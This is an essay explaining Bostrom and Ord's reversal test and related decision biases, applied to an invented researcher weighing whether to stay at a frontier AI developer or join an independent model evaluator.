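# The reversal test and the decision to stay in a job at an AI developer

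## The decision to stay, and the biases suspected in it

The reversal test checks whether someone who prefers to leave things as they are has reasons for the preference, or holds it only because things are already that way. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for a dispute about genetic engineering. Many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether lowering it would have good consequences, and ask for an explanation if they say no. A simpler, related check for a person with a job is to ask, "Would you join today if you were not already here?"

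Both checks bear on whether to stay in a job at a frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models. An employee may believe that her work could contribute to a catastrophe. She may be able to make the models safer if she stays, and she would keep her income and colleagues, but by leaving she would stop adding to the danger and could work against it from outside. People who agree about the danger sometimes decide differently about staying. An Anthropic researcher resigned over it in September 2026, while two colleagues who publicly backed parts of his warning stayed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

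She keeps the job by doing nothing, whereas leaving takes a letter of resignation and probably some months of looking for other work. Her manager does not regularly ask whether she wants to stay. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, the paper that named the bias, point out that outside the laboratory a person often has to notice that there is a decision to make, and that if she doesn't, the status quo continues.

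### An invented employee

Joan, an invented example, has worked for three years at a frontier AI developer. She spends 60% of her time making its models more capable and 40% on safety. The company has granted her shares, some of which have not yet vested, meaning that she will own them only if she still works there on certain future dates. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests developers' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has offered her a job. She thinks there is a real chance that models of the kind she helps to build will cause a catastrophe.

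Joan has thought about the offer and would rather stay. Is she judging the two jobs on their merits, or does she favour her current job because it is already hers?

### The suspected biases

Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational or inappropriate preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser use the term more loosely, for any tilt towards the status quo, including one that a rational person would show when switching is expensive. They describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich on rye for lunch every working day for 26 years. One day in 1968 he ordered chicken salad on whole wheat, and he ate chicken salad every working day from then on. On the narrower definition, the 26 years of ham and cheese don't by themselves show bias, because he may have liked that sandwich.

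A *reference point* is the state against which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. Shops sometimes charge less for cash than for credit cards, and Bostrom and Ord recount how the card companies lobbied to have the difference labelled a "cash discount" and not a "credit card surcharge". The prices are the same under either label, but the label affects which price the customer takes as normal, and so whether she sees a gain in paying cash or a loss in using the card. People tend to take whatever they have now as their reference point, which for Joan would be the job at the developer. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give maintaining the status quo as their example of a neutral outcome.

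*Loss aversion* is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) gives the standard illustration. Years ago, an economist bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle that would now sell for $200 a bottle at auction. He occasionally drinks a bottle, but he would neither sell one for $200 nor buy one at that price.

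Put the last two ideas together and a preference for the present job follows almost mechanically. Let *G* stand for everything that would be better for Joan at the evaluator and *L* for everything that would be worse, both on one scale. If she weighs them evenly, she moves when *G* is greater than *L*. If losses count λ times as much as gains, she moves only when *G* is greater than λ*L*. Kahneman and colleagues put λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. Say *G* is 10 and *L* is 7. An even weighing gives +3 and she should accept the offer, but with losses doubled she gets 10 − 14 = −4 and turns it down. Now suppose she had started at the evaluator and the developer had made the offer. What were gains are now losses, so the move scores 7 − 20 = −13, and she turns that down too. With λ at 2 she will keep whichever of the two jobs she happens to hold, so long as neither *G* nor *L*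 is more than double the other. (The points are invented, and a ratio measured on modest sums of money may not carry over to careers.)

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Sunk-cost bias is the tendency to carry on with something because of such costs. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) adapts an example from Richard Thaler in which a man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy a $12 ticket. A blizzard begins, and the winner decides that three hours in the snow would be worse than missing the game. His friend insists on going so as not to waste the $12, although that money is gone whether or not he goes. Arkes and Blumer think the wish not to appear wasteful drives the effect, and they extend it to cases without money, such as a person who keeps a terrible job because she spent a year training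 for it. Joan's three years could influence her in the same way. Her unvested shares are not a sunk cost, because they are a future payment that depends on her staying, so she can reasonably take them into account.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm done by action as worse than equal harm done by inaction. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a club tennis player who dines with a far stronger opponent the night before their final. He knows that the opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version he recommends the dressing. In another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. The player's intention and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both versions, but many people judge the recommendation more harshly. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments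 and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions.

It does turn up in decisions, though. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron (1992) cite their own finding that many people would leave a child unvaccinated against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000, even when the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000 or fewer.

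### Telling the biases apart

Status quo bias and sunk-cost bias both look like reluctance to quit, and someone who has been in a job for three years will usually have both. But they are separate errors, and each can occur without the other.

Status quo bias can occur without any past investment. In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, a person inherits a portfolio from a great-uncle, much of it in shares of one moderately risky company, and can rearrange it at almost no cost. The heir did not choose those shares and has put nothing into them, but people still favour them more than they do when the inheritance comes as cash. Sunk-cost bias can also occur when there is no default, meaning an option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and later a $50 ticket for a trip to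 Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that both trips fell on the same weekend. They could return neither ticket and had to pick one trip. Neither trip was the default, and slightly more than half the students chose the more expensive one over the one they expected to enjoy more.

The same separation is possible with Joan. In her first week at the developer she had invested next to nothing in the job, but it was already her status quo and she could have clung to it on that ground alone. Suppose instead that the company closed tomorrow and two others made her offers, one of which would use her three years of specialised experience and one of which would not. She would have no present job to cling to. She could still take the first offer because the second would make those years feel wasted, and that would be a sunk-cost error. (If she took it because the experience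 would make her better at the work, it would be no error at all.)

Omission bias is harder to separate from status quo bias, because keeping a job normally requires no action. Ritov and Baron separated the two with scenarios in which a change happens unless someone objects. In one, a removal firm transfers a group of workers to another firm, but any worker who objects can keep his old job, so he must act to preserve the status quo. Across their experiments, people favoured inaction fairly reliably and the status quo hardly at all, which suggests that some apparent status quo bias is reluctance to act. If Joan had a fixed-term contract that lapsed unless she signed a renewal, reluctance to act would lead her to leave the company, while attachment to the present state would lead her to stay.

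Resigning is an act and staying is not, so a plain reluctance to do anything about her employment would favour staying. But her daily work, training models, also consists of acts. If a model she helped to build does harm, she may feel that she caused it. If she leaves and a flaw she would have caught goes unnoticed, she may feel that she only failed to prevent the harm. Omission bias about the harm would therefore favour leaving. Which tendency is stronger probably varies from person to person.

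### Why a preference for staying is not evidence of bias

Laboratory studies of these biases rely on random assignment. If an experimenter hands out two kinds of gift at random, about half the recipients should get the one they like less, so if almost nobody wants to swap, that suggests bias. Companies do not hand out jobs at random. Joan applied to the developer because she preferred it to her alternatives at the time. If neither she nor those alternatives have changed much, she would still prefer it if her preferences were consistent. We should therefore expect most people who chose their job to want to keep it, even without bias.

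Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several other reasons a rational person might stay put. Moving takes effort and money, and an employer and a worker both invest in skills that are useful mainly at that firm. Looking for something better can be slow, expensive and uncertain, so it may be sensible to keep even a badly paid job. Joan already has an offer, so she doesn't need to search, but she has spent three years in her present job and knows the other only from a few conversations. Their last reason is that thinking takes effort, so someone who weighed a choice carefully once can reasonably defer to that judgement until circumstances change in some important way. This applies only partly to Joan, since the models she would be working on next year are not the ones she signed up to build three years ago.

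Bostrom and Ord also consider the possibility that people who refuse to swap a gift have grown fond of it. This fondness may be a brute fact about human emotions, neither rational nor irrational, and a person who acts on it makes no mistake. If Joan would miss her team, that is a real drawback of leaving.

Not all the suspected errors favour staying, and a resignation can be as poorly reasoned as a decision to stay. Bostrom and Ord accept that the people they accuse of status quo bias could reply by alleging a bias in favour of the new. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss other researchers' suggestions that a bias towards action, the opposite of omission bias, sometimes exists.

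A preference for staying does not by itself show whether bias is behind it, and introspection may not help much either, so there is a case for an explicit test. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser talked to their participants afterwards, most readily accepted that people in general lean towards the status quo, but seemed unaware that they might do so themselves and were slightly sceptical when told.

### What is best for her, and what she may do to others

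"Should Joan stay?" runs together two questions that can have different answers.

The personal question is which job is better for Joan. Her salary, shares, interest in the work, friendships and peace of mind all count, and she need not justify her preferences, because the question is partly about what she likes. The moral question concerns everyone else. If the developer's models might cause a catastrophe, most of the people at risk have no say in whether she helps to build them, and her fondness for her team matters little by comparison. Bostrom and Ord make the same division, restricting their article to ethics and setting prudence aside, because somebody making an ethical judgement has to get it right and cannot dismiss a charge of bias by saying that she likes things as they are. People's feelings about a change still count among its many consequences.

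The moral question divides again, into what would be *best* and what is *permissible*. To find out what would be best, Joan has to compare how things are likely to go if she stays at the developer and if she moves to the evaluator, allowing for whoever would take her place. What is permissible may depend on more than that. Many moral theories include deontological constraints, which are rules against certain kinds of act that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better result. Someone who accepts such a rule might conclude that Joan must not help build something that could kill large numbers of people, even if her replacement would build it just as fast. Bostrom and Ord consider only consequences and leave open whether such constraints exist.

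What counts as a bias also depends on one's view of constraints. Spranca and colleagues grant that people usually have good reasons to treat harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, because omissions may come from ignorance, and acts tend to involve worse intentions and more effort. Once intentions, knowledge and outcomes are equal, they regard any remaining difference as an error, and can cite Jonathan Bennett, Peter Singer and R. M. Hare in support. Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock, hold that the distinction matters in itself. Spranca and colleagues reply that this view ultimately rests on intuitions about cases, and that philosophers' intuitions are open to the same biases as anyone else's. Suppose Joan says that she could live with a catastrophe she failed to prevent, but not with one she helped to build. If Spranca and colleagues are right, she is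 probably showing omission bias, but if the distinction matters in itself, she may have given a sound moral reason to resign.

The personal and moral answers can also differ. The job at the developer might be better for Joan even though she ought not to hold it. Or the world might be somewhat safer if she worked at the evaluator, but moving there would require such a sacrifice from her that she is morally permitted to stay.

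## How Bostrom and Ord's reversal test works

Each side in the dispute about raising human intelligence can accuse the other of bias, so Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to decide between the two sides' intuitions. They ask only whether raising intelligence through genetic engineering would have good long-term consequences on balance, and they assume the procedure is medically safe. In a University of Oxford recording, Bostrom uses a simpler example, a safe pill that slightly raises IQ.

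Even if we set aside medical risk, we can't calculate whether a more intelligent society would be better than ours. We can't predict what it would be like, and if we could, we might still disagree about whether it was better. Bostrom and Ord point out that the same is true of deciding whether to marry. People have to rely on intuitive judgement, and removing a strong bias from that judgement will sometimes improve it more than gathering further facts would.

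Some opponents of cognitive enhancement expect that more intelligent people would get bored more quickly or invent more destructive weapons. Others doubt that enhancement would bring any benefit if everybody had it. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, wonders what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. Supporters find this opposition puzzling, since almost everyone approves of education, which improves thinking by more familiar means.

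### The simple test

The test begins with a person who believes that changing some quantity, which Bostrom and Ord call a parameter, in one direction would have bad consequences overall. They then ask her about a change in the opposite direction. If she thinks it would be good, she passes, because she is not attached to the present value. If she thinks it would also be bad, she has to explain why changing the parameter could not improve things. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

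Most people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. This commits them to the view that human intelligence is now at a *local optimum*, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, though a distant point might be better still. Bostrom and Ord think it odd to believe this without a reason, because for most parameters very few of the possible values are local optima.

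Suppose an office thermostat runs from 10 to 30 degrees, and the staff work best at 20 and steadily worse the further the temperature is from that. If the dial is at 18, turning it up by a degree would help. If it is at 25, turning it down would help. Only between 19.5 and 20.5, which is 5% of the dial, would a one-degree move in either direction make things worse. Somebody who rejects both moves is claiming that the dial is already in that 5%. She may be right, but we would expect her to have some evidence.

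That 5% is a sensible starting estimate only if nobody chose the setting for its effects. If the office manager spent last winter adjusting the dial in response to complaints, a setting near 20 would be no surprise. The estimate would also be too low if the staff had several favourite temperatures with worse ones in between, because each would be a local optimum.

The size of the change matters too. With the dial at 18, turning it six degrees up to 24 or down to 12 makes things worse, although 18 isn't the best setting. The same is true of a six-degree move in either direction from anywhere between 17 and 23, which is 30% of the dial. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. A person who rejects two drastic changes may have good grounds for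 rejecting both, but she has not yet given a reason to reject a small one.

### Passing and failing

A person who fails the test may still be right about the change. Normally, whoever proposes a change has to argue for it, but the test shifts the burden of proof to those who reject changes in both directions. Bostrom and Ord say that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified, and that in many cases people can meet that burden.

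The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass the reversal test without further explanation. He thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden" in their children, and Bostrom and Ord read him as holding that parents already have too much influence over how their children turn out. If so, he opposes increasing that influence but would welcome reducing it.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, raised many doubts about much longer lives in its report *Beyond Therapy*, and wondered whether, if these doubts were sound, people already live too long. The council then said that it would not want shorter lives, though it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either, and it soon dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to argue for that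 view.

If someone's considered judgement changes once she has thought about the reversed question, Bostrom and Ord also infer that status quo bias had affected her earlier judgement. This seems too quick. She may have changed her mind because the question led her to notice something she had missed, such as how much a society depends on its most able scientists.

### Four explanations an opponent might give

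Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of meeting the burden, and argue that none of them succeeds for intelligence.

An opponent might say that evolution has already produced the best value. This is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have worked against people whose hearts were much too large or too small. But the conditions that shaped human intelligence have changed. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now that chocolate bars are easy to get. Larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have failed to produce an improvement that required several mutations at once. And natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, which may include cheating and cruelty, so the traits it favours don't necessarily make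 anyone's life better.

The opponent might appeal instead to *transition costs*, the costs of getting from one state to another. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because switching would be so expensive. Someone who gives this explanation doesn't have to believe that the present value is best. Bostrom and Ord accept this explanation for opposing a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and there is no obvious benefit in everybody being taller.

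Bostrom and Ord are less concerned about the disruption from raising intelligence. Schools would need new curricula, but they already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons. Some parents would have children much cleverer than themselves, as some already do. The disruption would also happen only once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. If the disruption did 100 units of harm and the benefit were 10 units a year, the benefits would equal the harm after ten years. No one has such figures for intelligence, however, so people have to weigh the harm against the benefits by intuition, and Bostrom and Ord admit that status quo bias can influence that judgment again.

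Someone who doubts that our present intelligence is ideal might still fear that raising it would turn out badly. Bostrom and Ord answer this argument from risk by pointing out that surprises can be good as well as bad. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible harms outweigh the possible benefits once both are weighted by probability. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. More intelligence might also help people cope with existing dangers such as pandemics, so even a very cautious person should not assume that refusing it is the safe choice.

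In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Clarke (2016) is not persuaded by the example of the tribe. He agrees that its members would probably live longer if they became as intelligent as we are, but sees no good reason to think that they would be happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. A longer, equally happy life would still be a gain on most views, but a smaller one than Bostrom and Ord describe.

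The last explanation comes from *person-affecting* ethics. In the version Bostrom and Ord discuss, we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general moral reason to create additional people with good lives. Choosing to have more intelligent children might then benefit nobody, if it meant that different children were born. Bostrom and Ord reply that a more capable younger generation could benefit people alive now, for instance by finding cures for their diseases.

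Raising the intelligence of people who already exist fits person-affecting ethics more easily. Almost everyone agrees it would be foolish to eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent. Anyone who thinks a small loss would be bad for her should either accept that a small gain would be good for her or explain why her current intelligence is just right. A very large gain is harder to judge because it might turn her into a different person, although growing up also changes children greatly and we don't usually think that is bad for them.

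### Whether the burden is fair

In *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about speculative technologies, Nordmann (2007) objects to asking opponents of enhancement for a justification at all. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of the threat. In his view, Bostrom and Ord exempt supporters of enhancement from this requirement and make those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future defend themselves. He compares this to the creationist argument that if biologists cannot prove evolutionary theory with certainty, they should accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

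Clarke thinks the comparison fails. Creationists want equal treatment for the two theories, which would excuse them from the burden of proof without placing one on biologists. They also avoid the overwhelming evidence for evolution, and there seems to be no similar body of evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to avoid. A simpler reply is that the burden falls only on a person who has claimed both that more intelligence would be worse and that less would be worse. Someone who says she has no idea and would rather think about global warming has claimed neither, so she owes no explanation. Nordmann's position looks much like this.

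Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false choice, in which a person must either believe that human intelligence is already at its best possible level or support raising it. This is too harsh, because a person can reject both options by citing transition costs or risk, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such arguments can succeed. They reject these arguments only for intelligence, so Nordmann would need to show that they are wrong about that case.

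Clarke argues that the definition of the test needs changing and that Bostrom and Ord should state the burden of proof more clearly. He also thinks opponents of enhancement can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord do not recognise.

The definition overstates what an opponent of a change must show. Read literally, it requires her to explain why changing the parameter *could not* improve our position. But Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs and risk as explanations, and someone who cites either may agree that the change could improve our position. For example, an American who opposes the metric system because of the cost of switching may agree that the country would be better off if it had switched long ago. She only has to show that the improvement is not worth the cost.

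It is also unclear how much failing the test shows. By the definition, failure gives reason to *suspect* bias, but later in the paper Bostrom and Ord write that if the opponents cannot pass the test, "the indictment of status quo bias stands". The first, weaker claim is easier to defend. An experienced cook may know that a soup needs neither more salt nor less without being able to say why. And a person who rejects both changes for no good reason might be showing omission bias instead, because both require somebody to act.

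The reversal test also cannot catch a bias towards progress, which Hofmann (2020) contrasts with status quo bias in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*. Someone who thinks that raising intelligence would be good and lowering it bad will always pass the test without having to explain herself, even if she simply likes new technology. Passing is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

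### The double reversal test

Because people have to weigh transition costs by intuition, Bostrom and Ord add a second test. They imagine that a poison has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. They say people should surely take the therapy.

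Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. As people recover from the damage, the therapy will leave them more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to prevent this by pouring new poison into the water or having brain surgery. But if people do nothing, they end up with the higher intelligence that opponents of enhancement said would be worse than the status quo.

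The general test has the same stages and is for someone who thinks that raising or lowering a parameter would be bad. She imagines that an outside factor is about to move the parameter in one direction, and decides whether to intervene to cancel the movement. She then imagines that the factor is about to disappear, and decides whether to undo the intervention. If she would intervene and would not undo it, Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong though not conclusive case for making the same intervention now, without the outside factor.

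Bostrom and Ord explain the test by separating two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present level of the parameter or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. People have to act to keep intelligence at its present level when the poison arrives. They would have to act again to keep it there when the poison leaves, but this time they don't want to, so it seems that they were not so attached to that level.

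Bostrom and Ord believe that the second test already accounts for transition costs. When the poison disappears and people become more intelligent, schools will have to change their curricula and legislators may want to revise the tax code, just as they would after an ordinary enhancement. Anyone who decides, all things considered, to let intelligence rise has already accepted those costs. They argue that the same applies to the other three explanations. A footnote extends the story to a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then by a recovery, until people are far more intelligent than they are today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison at any point in the series.

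Clarke calls this test rather complicated and could find no published work that applied it. He refers to criticisms by Nordmann and by Christian Weidemann, who wrote a chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics for *Size Matters* (Ach and Weidemann, 2009), a collection on nanotechnology and medicine.

Transition costs remain a difficulty, because undoing an intervention has a cost of its own. Let *G* be the lasting benefit of higher intelligence, *A* the cost of adapting society to it, *C* the cost of the therapy and *R* the cost of reversing it. Without the poison, the therapy is worth having if *G* is greater than *A* + *C*. Once the poison has gone, people have already had the therapy, so *C* no longer counts. Keeping the higher intelligence then gives them *G* − *A* and reversing the therapy gives them −*R*, so they should keep it if *G* is greater than *A* − *R*, which is an easier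 condition to meet. Suppose *G* is 5, *A* is 6, *C* is 1 and *R* is 3. An ordinary enhancement would score 5 − 7 = −2, so people should refuse it. After the poison has gone, keeping the higher intelligence scores −1 and reversing the therapy scores −3, so they should keep it. Someone could therefore give both of the answers that Bostrom and Ord expect and still be right to oppose enhancement.

The best reply is to suppose that when the poison disappears, everyone can take a free, painless pill that returns them to their old level of intelligence. Someone who refuses the pill on the merits must think that *G* is greater than *A*. The therapy is affordable by assumption, so *C* is small, and she should also support an ordinary enhancement unless *G* only just exceeds *A*. Pouring poison into the water is a much less useful example, because people have other reasons to object to it.

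Omission bias could also affect the answer, because after the poison has gone people can let intelligence rise by doing nothing. Bostrom and Ord grant that the difference between acting and allowing might matter morally, but say that it is very hard to find a decisive difference in the expected consequences. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the distinction matters in itself, but it doesn't correct for a bias towards inaction in someone's estimate of the consequences. One could check for this bias by supposing that the therapy will wear off as the poison disappears unless people take a second dose. If someone would let a permanent therapy continue but would refuse a free and harmless second dose, her answers depend on whether she has to act, and we learn little from them about which level of intelligence is better.

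### What the tests apply to

Both tests concern only consequences, so they do not address the objection that enhancement breaks a moral rule. Bostrom and Ord think the tests can still help when an argument about moral rules includes a claim about consequences. For example, some critics say that genetic engineering would give the living too much control over the unborn. If they mean that more control would be bad for people, one can ask them whether less control would be good.

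The parameter also has to be continuous, meaning it can go up or down by degrees. When there are several options, Bostrom and Ord suggest comparing them in pairs. They accept that the test will be more useful in some cases than in others, and leave open how far their example of intelligence generalises. Clarke argues that they still overestimate the range of cases in which it is useful.

Some quantities really are at a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord give the example of someone whose welfare is average for her society. Making her either better or worse off would increase inequality, so a person who cares about equality can object to both changes on that ground without bias. A person who also cares about how well people's lives go will have to weigh that against equality.

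Bostrom and Ord say the test also applies to an individual's decisions about her own good. To use it on a job, a person would have to find something about the job that comes in degrees, which she doesn't need to do when asking whether she would join today. The EA Forum's entry on the reversal test treats that sort of question as a separate check, in which a person imagines that the alternative is the status quo.

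Nordmann has a more basic objection to thinking in terms of parameters. He says a human being is not a collection of parameters, each either at its best value or not, that we could improve one at a time. In his view, what people are like depends on their history, and he complains that Bostrom and Ord do not understand approaches to ethics that start from this idea.

Bostrom and Ord can reply that they ask about the overall consequences of a change, including its effects on everything else in a person's life. We can ask how a small loss of sleep would affect somebody without assuming that her sleep is separate from her mood. But Nordmann is right that looking at one parameter at a time can mislead. Suppose a restaurant has five cooks and five ovens, and each cook needs an oven. A sixth cook would have nowhere to work, and dismissing one would leave an oven idle. The owner can correctly explain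 why both more cooks and fewer would be worse, so she passes the test. Yet the restaurant might do much better with six of each. She could discover this by retaking the test with a cook and an oven as a single unit, but she would first have to notice that the two need to be changed together.

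## Applying the reversal test to a job at an AI developer

Joan can stay at the developer or move to the evaluator. Bostrom and Ord's test applies only to something that can increase or decrease by degrees, and her choice is between two separate options. If she thinks leaving would be bad, we can't ask whether the opposite change would also be bad, because the opposite of leaving is joining, and she has already joined.

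### Why a choice between two jobs does not fit

People who reject changing a parameter in either direction need to explain why, because few values of a parameter are local optima. If a dial has twenty settings, one of which is best, and nobody chose the present setting for its effects, the chance that it is the best one is 1 in 20. With only two settings, the chance is 1 in 2. Joan is also choosing between two options, and she picked her job because she liked it, which should improve the odds further. Her claim that her current job is the better one therefore doesn't require an unlikely coincidence.

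Suppose Joan also has an offer from a rival developer more reckless than her own. We could then place the three employers on a scale of caution, with hers between the rival and the evaluator. Turning down both offers would not be suspicious, because one of the three jobs must be best and, if we know nothing else about them, there is a 1 in 3 chance that it is the middle one.

Bostrom and Ord suggest comparing several options in pairs, but the options in their example differ by degree. They imagine that a government has allowed an enhancement onto the market, and ask whether a measure that increased inequality would be an improvement. Someone who says no, and also rejects measures that would reduce inequality, has to explain why the present amount of redistribution is right.

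Joan could also imagine dividing her week between the two jobs, though an evaluator would be unlikely to employ someone on a developer's payroll. Even as a thought experiment, this doesn't help much. If the developer's job is better, five days there are probably better than four, and she can't compare five with six because her working week has only five days.

Joan may still be biased. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention staying in the same job as one way people stick with the status quo. If Joan gives losses twice the weight of gains, she could keep whichever job she had, simply because she had it. The reversal test can't detect this, so she needs another way to check her choice between the jobs.

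### Quantities within the job

Several features of Joan's present job come in degrees: the share of it that is capability work, meaning work that makes the models more capable (60%), her hours, her rank, how many of the company's decisions she objects to, and how much recklessness she would tolerate before resigning. Bostrom and Ord never apply their test to a job, so using it on these quantities is an adaptation.

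The reversal test works less well for some features of the job than for others. Promotions come in a few large steps, and the test gives a less definite answer about large changes. There are also real considerations for and against being promoted. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a post by a researcher about to join a safety team, suggests that only quite senior people have much freedom over what they work on. But its author would worry most about money distorting the judgement of the people who decide which models to release.

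It is easier to test how often Joan objects to decisions. Suppose she objects to one decision in ten. She thinks her managers would stop listening if she objected more, and that she would have no influence if she objected less. Both fears are reasonable, and together they suggest that the best rate is somewhere between never and always, but they don't show that it is one in ten. According to the same post, changing a company's priorities from inside is probably much harder than people expect, and many safety-focused employees left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders. The post also credits employees' support with keeping Sam Altman in charge after the board tried to remove him in 2023. If employees have more influence together than alone, Joan might do better to object less often and with more colleagues.

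Her tolerance for risk is harder to test, because it can change without her noticing. Suppose she would resign if the company released a model without any safety tests. She can ask whether a stricter line would be better, such as resigning if the company shortened the tests. But suppose she held that stricter line a year ago and stayed when the company shortened its tests. Each year she thinks her line is about right, and it is always just beyond what the company is doing. The best line is unlikely to have moved in step with the company's conduct.

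A commenter on the EA Forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* worries about employees being "frogboiled", or changed so gradually that they don't notice, and suggests the possibility of setting red lines in advance and committing to reverse course if they reach them. If Joan wrote down her red lines and dated the note, she could later check whether they had moved. The note would not help if she ignored it. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours stresses that people in these roles must actually be willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful.

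For any of these quantities, Joan must decide whether she is asking the personal question or the moral one. If she likes a 60% share because she enjoys capability work, that does little to answer the moral question. If she thinks helping to build such models is wrong whatever the consequences, the only permissible share is zero.

### Asking why 60% is right

Joan thinks that 70% would be worse for everyone, because she would speed up the development of dangerous models and have less time for safety. She thinks 50% would be worse too. On the same assumptions as for the office thermostat, moving ten points up and moving ten points down would both make things worse only if her present share is within five points of the best one. If nobody had chosen her share for its effects, it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of being that close.

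She also has to be clear about what 50% means. Joan works 50 hours a week, 30 on capabilities and 20 on safety. She could get to 50% by moving five hours from capabilities to safety, which would leave 25 hours on each, or by working ten fewer hours on capabilities, which would leave 20 on each. These changes have different effects, so she might reasonably favour one and oppose the other.

Suppose Joan explains that her team needs her to watch over its training runs three days a week, which is 60% of her working time. If she did two days, the company would hire another full-time engineer to cover the third, and that engineer would spend the other four days making the models more capable. If she did four, she would have nothing useful to do on the fourth day and would lose a day of safety work. This is a good answer, and she can check part of it by asking her manager whether the company would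 hire someone.

She might say instead that she and her manager have tried other shares. At 50%, her colleagues stopped inviting her to the meetings where they planned training runs, and her safety research suffered because she no longer knew what they were building. At 70%, she had too little time for the research. This is also a good answer, because they settled on 60% after seeing how the alternatives worked out. Bostrom and Ord speculate that status quo bias may affect views on economic policy less than views on changing human nature, perhaps because people have more experience thinking about economic changes. Joan's experience of other shares may likewise make her less prone to the bias.

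Not every negotiated figure has this kind of support. If Joan's manager wanted 80% and she wanted 40%, splitting the difference explains how they reached 60% but not why it would be best. In that case, Joan thinks less capability work would be better, so she passes the test without having to explain anything. She may still have a good reason not to reopen the negotiation, such as a fear that her manager would take her off safety work altogether.

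If Joan says only that 60% is a good balance, she has repeated her claim without explaining it. She could argue instead that if she did less capability work, somebody else would do it. It is hard to know how far this is true, and *Reasons for and against* says that the next best hire may or may not be much worse. If Joan is completely replaceable on capabilities, cutting her share of that work would not slow the company down, but it would free some of her time for safety. The argument therefore favours a lower share unless she is completely replaceable on safety too. If she is replaceable on both, her share makes no difference to the result, and she was wrong to say that 50% would be worse.

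If Joan can't explain the 60%, she has reason to suspect bias and to think about asking for a different share, but she doesn't yet have a reason to leave. Even if each reduction in her capability work, from 60% to 50% to 40% and on to zero, were an improvement, it wouldn't follow that she should take the job at the evaluator, where she would do none. The two jobs differ in other ways. At the evaluator, she would lose access to unreleased models and to the developer's computing power, but she would be in a better position to challenge the developer's decisions publicly. She has to weigh those differences separately.

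### A reorganisation

Joan may reply that 50% would be better in itself, but that the trouble of changing her share would outweigh the benefit. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly for replies like this. The version for Joan is invented and modelled on their story about the poisoned water.

Suppose Joan rejects both 80% and 40%, and the company announces a reorganisation that will raise her share of capability work from 60% to 80%. *Reasons for and against* warns that a company may move a safety researcher to less beneficial projects, so something like this could easily happen. Joan objects, and her manager permanently gives a colleague one day a week of her capability work, which is 20% of her week, so she stays at 60%. Two years later the company undoes the reorganisation. Her colleague still has the work she gave up, so her share will now fall to 40% unless she objects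 again. Would she ask for more capability work to stay at 60%?

If she wouldn't, she has a strong but not conclusive reason to hand over a day's work now and go straight to 40%. The reorganisation corresponds to the poison and the handover to the gene therapy, and Joan faces the same two decisions in the same order. The poison lowers intelligence while the reorganisation raises Joan's share, but Bostrom and Ord's general definition allows a change in either direction.

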